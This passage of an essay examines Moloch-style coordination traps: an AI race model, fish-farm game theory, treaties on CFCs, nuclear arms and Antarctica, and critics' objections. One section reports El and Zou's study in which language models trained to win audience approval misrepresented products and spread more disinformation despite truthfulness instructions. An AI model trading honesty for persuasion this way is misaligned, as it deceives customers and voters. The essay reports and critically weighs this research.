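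If that assumption is right, Boeree's analysis gives the view some support. A country that slows down alone may still suffer the same disaster, or may avoid one but have to live under its rival's terms. This is a reason to doubt that one side's restraint will achieve much, but not to reject an agreement that binds both sides.

In the model of Armstrong and his colleagues, the enmity *e* is each side's fear of the other's victory. With five teams, *μ* = 2 and no information about capability, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. The researchers suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. This works if the two sides overestimate how bad it would be to lose. If the winner really would impose a dictatorship on everyone else, the fear is justified and goodwill won't reduce it much. The argument for racing therefore depends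 mostly on what the rival would do with AGI and whether it would stop if it saw the other side stop.

Another objection is that slowing the race could concentrate power. In most settings of the model, having fewer teams is better, but the model includes only the teams' own payoffs. Everybody else might prefer five competing developers to a single one that nobody can challenge, even if that were somewhat less safe. Boeree takes this objection seriously. When discussing access to dangerous information, she told Topol that she wanted to avoid both "tyranny" and "self-terminating chaos" but didn't know how. One can call a race unhealthy by her distinction without claiming that a monopoly would be better.

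### Better tools for bad incentives

Boeree also told Hear This Idea that AI will speed up any industry whose incentives are already bad, because people will use it wherever there is money in it. This claim doesn't depend on a race between the companies that build AI. Her examples are companies that get better at marketing alcohol and dealers who use AI to sell as much methamphetamine as possible. In *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, Schmachtenberger and Boeree raise a similar concern, that AI will increase the pressure on the whole economic system.

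Making AI obedient wouldn't solve this problem, because an assistant that did exactly what a drug dealer wanted would make things worse. The condition Boeree gave Topol was that AI be aligned with "the best of humanity", which is much more demanding than aligning it with whoever is paying for it.

AI will speed up good industries too, and Boeree gives clean energy as an example. Whether the world gains overall depends on which industries it helps most, and she doesn't claim to know. Her interviewer asked why profit-seeking companies haven't already ruined the world, and suggested they are clumsy. A company with twice as many staff doesn't get twice as much done, and it learns slowly from its quarterly results. Boeree expects groups of AI agents to avoid many of these limits, and even expects their output to grow faster than their number. She was guessing, and said she is no expert on how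 companies work.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested part of this claim. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions for each task, and another AI system, playing 20 people with different personalities, chose between them and explained its choices. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict the audience's explanations.

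Another AI system checked what the models wrote before and after training. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen, choices only | Qwen, choices and comments | Llama before | Llama, choices only | Llama, choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in campaigns | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
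| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

El and Zou found that behaviour got worse under both training methods in nine of the ten pairs of model and behaviour, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell under both methods. In one example of the increase, the original Llama or Qwen pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material, but a version written after training described it as silicone, which wasn't in the product description.

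Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The most striking, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. Some of the headline comparisons also mix results from different training runs. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama trained only on choices, while the rise comes from Llama trained on comments as well. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

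Dishonesty and success didn't always increase together either. After training, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often but won hardly any more customers, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. The gains in persuasion do seem to carry over to real people. Human buyers preferred the trained Llama's sales text to the original model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, almost the same share as among the simulated customers.

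The experiment is evidence that training a model to win an audience can make it less honest, even when nobody asks it to lie. El and Zou measured the values given up to win but not whether all the competitors ended up worse off, so the experiment doesn't show a complete Moloch trap. If two sellers share a fixed number of customers and only one uses a trained model, that seller might get 56% of them. Once both use trained models, each presumably goes back to about half, but the extra misrepresentation remains. To find out whether the sellers also end up worse off, someone would have to measure what the training cost them and how many customers stopped trusting either seller.

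## How traps are escaped, and how strong they are

Boeree told Clearer Thinking that there are two ways to solve a Moloch trap. One is to change the rules so that the harmful move no longer gives an advantage. The other is to change the players, so that enough of them see where their choices lead and accept a small loss now for the good of the whole later. She said both looked "equally impossible, frankly" as ways to stop the media relying on clickbait. We can at least work out what each would take in the example of the lake of fish farms.

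### Changing the rules

Suppose an inspector fines every farm that runs without a filter. An owner gains $299 a month by switching a filter off, so a $300 fine makes filtering the better choice whatever the other farmers do. If the inspector catches a polluter in only one month out of ten, the fine has to be more than $2,990. Once every farm filters, nobody pays the fine and the only added cost is the inspector. The farmers would still be better off than on the ruined lake as long as inspection cost each of them less than $700 a month. A subsidy of $300 a month for each filter would also work, but somebody would have to pay $300,000 a month for it.

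Boeree told Hear This Idea that regulation has been the best way so far to limit the harm from badly aligned industries. She mentioned casinos, which have to make some effort to check whether their customers are becoming addicted, and polluters, which pay penalties if they don't switch to cleaner fuel.

A company can also try to change what it competes on. Greenberg suggested that social media platforms occasionally ask a few users, perhaps one in a thousand, how they feel about the time they just spent there. Users who felt good about it might stay loyal longer. Boeree first thought that platforms that asked would lose out to those that didn't, but she hoped users were now worried enough to reward the ones that did. Greenberg gave the example of Apple, which won goodwill this way with its stand on privacy, but he pointed out that privacy costs Apple less than it costs its competitors.

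### Changing the players

Persuading farmers to filter doesn't change the $299 a month that each can gain by stopping. A persuaded farmer must turn that money down every month, including the months when the neighbours take it. If 50 of the thousand farmers filter, each of them loses $250 a month while everyone else earns $50. If 301 filter, each of them earns $1 and everyone else earns $301. Members of a group larger than 300 are therefore better off than if nobody filtered, even when no one outside the group does, but each could still gain $299 a month by dropping out.

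Greenberg mentioned Kickstarter, a website that collects people's pledges to a project only if the total reaches a target. Farmers could sign a similar pledge to filter that binds nobody until all 1,000 have signed. If the other 999 sign, the last farmer can either sign and earn $700 or refuse and earn nothing. But a single stubborn farmer can block the agreement. Lowering the threshold to 900 prevents this, but anyone who expects 900 others to sign is then $299 better off staying out. Somebody must also enforce the pledge afterwards, which Kickstarter does by taking the money.

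Boeree was most excited about ways of checking on people without trusting them. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Greenberg had heard of a proposal to use related techniques in nuclear disarmament, so that inspectors could confirm that an object was a real warhead without learning how it worked. That would remove one reason for refusing inspections. The inspections still wouldn't show that a country had no other warheads hidden. Knowing that a rival has cheated also helps only if one can respond.

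Boeree's examples of change from below are the decline of slavery and the growing concern for animals. Greenberg objected that Americans were forced to give up slavery, and she agreed that the United States was a top-down case. In Britain, too, the campaigners won by getting Parliament to change the law. Persuasion often works by getting enough people to support a rule, so it doesn't have to convince every slave owner or fish farmer to give up the money voluntarily. Boeree thinks many traps need change from both above and below.

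### Three traps that countries escaped

Boeree takes hope from three international agreements. The first is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. She said on Hear This Idea that people gave up CFCs despite a massive economic incentive to keep using them, and found ways to build the same products without them.

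The incentive to keep using CFCs was weaker than that suggests. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that even if no other country joined in, cutting CFCs would benefit Americans far more than it cost them, mainly by preventing skin cancer. The United States was therefore like a fish farmer who loses $400 to his own farm's waste and would buy a $300 filter without any agreement. The protocol changed the payoffs for other countries by banning members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and by having rich members help poorer ones pay for the switch.

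The protocol is still in force in 2026, and every member of the United Nations belongs to it. It has ended nearly all production of the chemicals it covers. Boeree called the problem "by and large" a thing of the past. That is right about the emissions, but scientists advising the UN don't expect the ozone layer to recover until about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. There has also been cheating. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The cheating was easier to catch because anyone with the right instruments can detect CFCs in the air without permission to visit a factory.

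Her second example is the fall in nuclear warheads. In one interview she says they fell from 60,000 to about 13,000, and in the other she puts the lower figure at about 12,000. The Federation of American Scientists puts the peak higher, at roughly 70,300 in 1986, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,240 at the start of 2025, so she slightly understates the fall. But the 2025 total includes more than 2,000 retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. Recent declines have come mostly from dismantling warheads that were already retired, and China has been adding to its arsenal.

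Boeree credits nuclear arms cuts to treaties that "by and large, held". Inspections made it safer for each side to cut its arsenal, but so did the end of the Cold War, which left both sides with far more warheads than they needed to deter an attack. In 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each promised to withdraw thousands of short-range weapons without any treaty or inspections, which was closer to a change in the players than in the rules.

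Boeree said in 2023 that the arrangements were starting to break down, and they have weakened further since. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Donald Trump called for a new treaty instead. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Such a promise can hold for a while, but neither side has inspectors to check that the other is keeping it.

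She also mentions Argentina as a country that took a short-term risk for long-term good by leaving the nuclear arms race. But Argentina did so alongside its rival Brazil. In 1991, the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear facilities, which made restraint much less risky for both.

The third agreement is the Antarctic Treaty, which 12 countries signed in 1959. Boeree says it keeps the continent for peaceful scientific purposes only, but it also allows other peaceful activities, and more than 100,000 tourists now visit in a season. The treaty is still in force and has no expiry date. The signatories gave up little, because nobody could mine Antarctica at a profit and the seven countries that claimed territory did not have to renounce their claims. A later agreement bans mining, and from 2048 any of the treaty's voting members can ask for a conference to review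 that agreement. Countries have found it harder to agree about the surrounding ocean, where fishing is already profitable, and Russia and China have repeatedly blocked new marine reserves there.

| | CFCs | Nuclear warheads | Antarctica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of restraint | Low once substitutes existed | Low while both sides had a large surplus | Low, since mining didn't pay |
| Checking | Measurements of the air, plus national reports | Inspections until 2020, then mostly satellites and intelligence | Voting members may inspect any station |
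| Penalty for staying out | Loss of trade | None in the US–Russian treaties | None |
| Position in 2026 | In force | New START expired in February | In force |

All three examples required little sacrifice and had some way of checking compliance, but only the Montreal Protocol heavily penalized staying outside. Boeree is right that they show escape is possible. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, because she chose successes and left out failures such as the Canadian cod fishery. They also provide little evidence about traps where restraint requires a large sacrifice, as it would for an AI company that paused alone.

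### Whether the trap is overstated

Some of Alexander's critics think most traps are too weak to need a treaty. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people despair because they imagine something close to perfect competition. In a perfectly competitive market, many sellers offer identical products, anyone can enter, everyone has full information about the market, and the price falls to the cost of production. A seller who spends any more than that cost goes out of business. Real sellers usually have some profit margin, so a factory owner can pay more than the minimum wage and survive.

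Zvi goes through Alexander's examples and finds that most don't happen. Poisons don't keep getting into the coffee, most communities get most people to contribute, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. He makes an exception for the US Congress.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks competition must destroy everything of value, but a weaker one to Boeree, who claims only that it makes things worse than they need be. A country that spends a steady 3% of its income on weapons has not ruined itself, but it might still prefer that it and its neighbours all spent 1%. Some of the examples also turn out well because somebody has already changed the rules. Coffee, for instance, is safe partly because sellers who poison their customers can expect to be taken to court.

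The blog Nintil objects to Alexander's picture of people, arguing that niceness can win if we assume people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. In the country of electric shocks, for example, someone could tell their family over dinner that the system is nonsense. The rules would require the family to kill the speaker, but they wouldn't do it, and the idea could spread from one trusted circle to the next.

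Nintil doesn't say exactly what 95% means. Suppose it means that a farmer values somebody else's dollar at five cents. Running a filter saves the other farms $999, which is worth about $50 to this farmer. But it costs the farmer $299, so the farmer switches it off. To run it willingly, the farmer would have to value other people's dollars at about 30 cents.

But a farmer who values other people's dollars at five cents each might still report a neighbour. If the neighbour's filter goes back on, the farmer gains $1 a month, the other 998 farms gain $998 between them, and the neighbour loses $299. Together, that is worth about $36 to the farmer. A completely selfish farmer would report only if it took less than a dollar's worth of trouble. So Nintil may be right that a little kindness changes the outcome, provided there is a rule that farmers can help enforce.

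Nintil also points out that most real dilemmas are repeated. If the farmers agree to filter until someone cheats, and then all stop filtering for good, a cheat earns $999 in the first month and nothing after that, instead of $700 every month. Cheating doesn't pay as long as the farmer values a dollar next month at 30 cents or more today, as nearly anyone would. But the threat is hard to believe, because 999 farmers would have to ruin themselves to punish one. In Alexander's story, they put up with the first man who stays out of the pact. Fining only him would be a much more credible threat.

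Economists also propose changing who owns the lake. Alexander uses the farms to argue against libertarianism, but they also support the case for property rights. A single owner of all thousand farms would save $1,000 from each $300 filter, and so would install them all without any pact. Fish in the open sea are hard to fence in, so countries such as New Zealand and Iceland give fishermen tradable shares of a limited catch. On this view, Alexander's essay makes a familiar problem look mysterious, because a reader could finish it without learning that economists have long studied externalities and free riders and have designed taxes and bargains to deal with them. This criticism is fairer to the essay than to Alexander, who explains externalities clearly in his critique of libertarianism. Boeree wants companies to bear the costs they impose on others, which is the standard economic remedy.

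Economists also disagree about ownership. Bromley (2009), an applied economist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, accepts that national governments have failed to look after their fish, but calls privatisation a "utopian vision" that lets them give up managing fisheries altogether. Tradable shares also need a government to set the total catch and enforce that limit, so they change the rules more than they remove them.

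Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics, found that people who share a resource often manage it well without a private owner or a government in charge. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) is on Hear This Idea's reading list for the Boeree interview. In one of her cases, about a hundred fishermen at Alanya in Turkey had been fighting over the best places to fish. They listed the sites and drew lots for them each September. Every day each boat moved on to the next site, so everybody got a turn at the good ones. Cheating was easy to spot because a fisherman arriving for his turn at a good site would find the cheat already there.

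Ostrom also studied commons that failed. Those that lasted tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that the users had helped to make, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small. Her main cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people, so a lake with a thousand farms is well within that range. Alexander's farmers have a pact but apparently no monitors or penalties, and Ostrom's work suggests that real farmers would probably try one or the other. Her work gives less reason for optimism about a million influencers who will never meet, or about the whole world's use of oil.

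Alexander anticipated part of this criticism with his own list of things that hold traps back, but he fears technology will weaken most of them. Zvi partly agrees. He says holding out from day to day won't work against artificial general intelligence or any other very powerful optimiser, and he limits his optimism to nearer problems. They disagree mainly about how bad things are now.

Boeree's view is closer to the critics' than her image of a demon would suggest. She told Hear This Idea that people are "naturally very cooperative", like apes who behave like ants. In her account, early tribes punished or threw out anyone who took more than a fair share, and gossip helped identify them. She thinks this defence was always good enough until technology began to advance so quickly, but that one psychopath with enough technological power could now ruin things for everyone. Her history is brief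 and she cites no studies for it, but it fits Ostrom's cases. Gossip is much less effective against a company whose customers are on another continent than against a neighbour who has to go on living in the village.

### Whether Moloch is behind most big problems

Greenberg asked Boeree whether Moloch was a source of many of the world's biggest problems. "I would say, arguably, it's the source," she answered. She listed climate change, the clearing of the Amazon, the race to build AI and the loss of trust in online information, and said that with almost every big problem one ends up wishing people could coordinate.

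One test for a Moloch trap is whether the harm would stop if everybody causing it could sign a free and perfectly enforced agreement. This is stricter than asking whether coordination would help, because coordination helps with almost anything, including problems that a lack of coordination didn't cause. For example, governments could save many of the around 600,000 people malaria kills each year by working together, but the disease comes from a parasite.

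Cruelty fails this test, because people who enjoy hurting others wouldn't want to sign. Greenberg raised the case of a serial killer, and Boeree agreed that it falls outside Moloch. That case alone makes "the source" too strong. Indifference also fails the test. Nintil suggests that some sweatshop owners may not care much about their workers' safety, in which case competition isn't what stops them from improving it.

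Error can also cause harm without competition. Doctors bled their patients for centuries because they believed it helped, and an agreement among them would only have spread the practice. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people, largely because a single ruling party imposed disastrous farming policies. Once these policies were in place, local officials made the famine worse by competing to report huge harvests, which led the state to take grain that the villages couldn't spare.

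One can easily make this kind of claim for other gods. In *Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue inspired by *Meditations on Moloch*, a man blames almost all our suffering on one ancient Canaanite god. He means Mot, though his friend assumes he means Moloch.

Boeree's own examples fit the stricter test better, but not perfectly. Many news outlets might gladly sign an agreement to give up clickbait. Cattle farmers in the Amazon are less certain to sign, because even a farmer with no rivals could make money by turning forest into pasture, though Boeree says they don't want to cut down the whole forest and only do it because somebody else would. Climate change is partly a trap between countries, each of which would rather the others cut emissions. But much of the damage will fall on people who aren't born yet, so even an agreement that suited everyone alive might leave them with a large part of it.
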